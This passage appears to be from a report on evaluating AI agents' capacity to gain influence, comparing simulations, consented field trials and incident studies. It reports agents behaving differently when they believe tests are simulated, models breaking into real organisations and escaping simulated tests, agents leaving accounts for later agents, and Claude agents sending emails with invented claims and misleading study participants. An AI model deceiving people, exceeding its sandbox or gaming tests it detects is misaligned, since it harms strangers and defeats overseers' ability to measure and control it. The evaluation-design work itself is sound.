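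An agent's success in a test of influence could be misleading if it thinks its opponents are simulated, because it may lie or take risks that it would avoid with real people. Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. Evaluators could run some trials in which the agent has good reason to believe that the situation is real, and compare its behaviour. But models will be harder to deceive as they get better at spotting tests, and published descriptions of past tests will help them improve.

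### Simulations, field trials and incidents

Evaluators could run the test in a simulation or, with people's consent, in the real world. They could also do part of it by studying what agents have already done. Each method has a different weakness.

| Method | Realism | Cost | Risk to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Limited, because designers decide how people and markets respond | Low per run, so hundreds of runs are possible | Low if the agent really has no way out |
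| Field trial with consent | High, but only for small amounts of influence | High, in staff and waiting time as well as money | Moderate, because agents may contact people who never agreed |
| Study of incidents | Very high | Low for researchers, but possibly high for victims | The harm has already happened |

The condition on simulations is important, since several of the break-ins in 2026 began as simulated tests from which agents could reach the internet.

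Incidents are realistic because nobody arranged them, but this also makes them poor experiments, since nobody chose a goal at random or provided a baseline, and the number of failed attempts is usually unknown. They are most useful for finding routes to influence that a simulation's designers wouldn't have thought of. Before July 2026, for example, few people designing a test would have included agents that leave their accounts for later agents to use.

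A sensible programme would use simulations to measure success rates and a few field trials to check them. If an agent keeps its position in 80% of simulated communities but only one of ten real ones, the simulated opponents are probably too easy to beat, and the other simulated results deserve less weight. Ten field trials are enough to detect a gap that large.

Field trials raise ethical problems even when the stakes are low. In AI Village, the organisers found that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails promoting a game and a tool for checking people's eligibility for benefits. Most contained invented claims, for example about partnerships with charities. Only a few dozen arrived, because the other addresses didn't exist. When agents recruited people for their experiment, the organisers had to stop them from misleading participants about payment and approval by an ethics board.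 The agents also sent thank-you emails as a kindness, but some recipients regarded them as spam. The organisers have since told the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

That rule protects strangers, but it also removes one of the main ways an agent could gain influence. A fair test needs people the agent is free to approach. Evaluators could recruit a large group of volunteers, tell them that agents may contact them during the next six months, and explain afterwards which messages came from agents. A person could check any message to someone outside the group before it is sent. Volunteers who expect to hear from an AI agent will probably be more suspicious than the public, so the test might underestimate the agent's influence, but this seems acceptable if it avoids deceiving strangers.

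Kapoor and colleagues took some precautions of this kind. Their practice runs stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, a person had to approve the final release, and they told Apple about the results four weeks before publishing them. Still, the reviewers apparently had no chance to refuse to take part. Zhu and Cai argue more generally that people who never gave an agent any authority can still suffer from what it does, so they need to know about it and have a way to complain and get redress. In a field trial, this means they can reach someone who can stop the run.

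None of this would work for a test of significant influence. Evaluators can get consent from 200 volunteers to risk a £10,000 fund, but they couldn't get it from everyone who depends on a bank or a ministry before letting an agent try to take control of it. Uuk and colleagues think responsible research may never achieve high external validity for the most dangerous abilities. If they're right, a lack of realistic evidence wouldn't show that agents lack these abilities, because researchers couldn't safely run the tests that would produce it.

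Evaluators could still vary the stakes within safe limits. If an agent keeps control of a £100 fund in most runs but quickly loses a £10,000 one because members pay closer attention, that would be some reason to expect it to do worse with a company's budget. If its success doesn't fall as the stakes rise, there would be more reason to worry about amounts too large to test.
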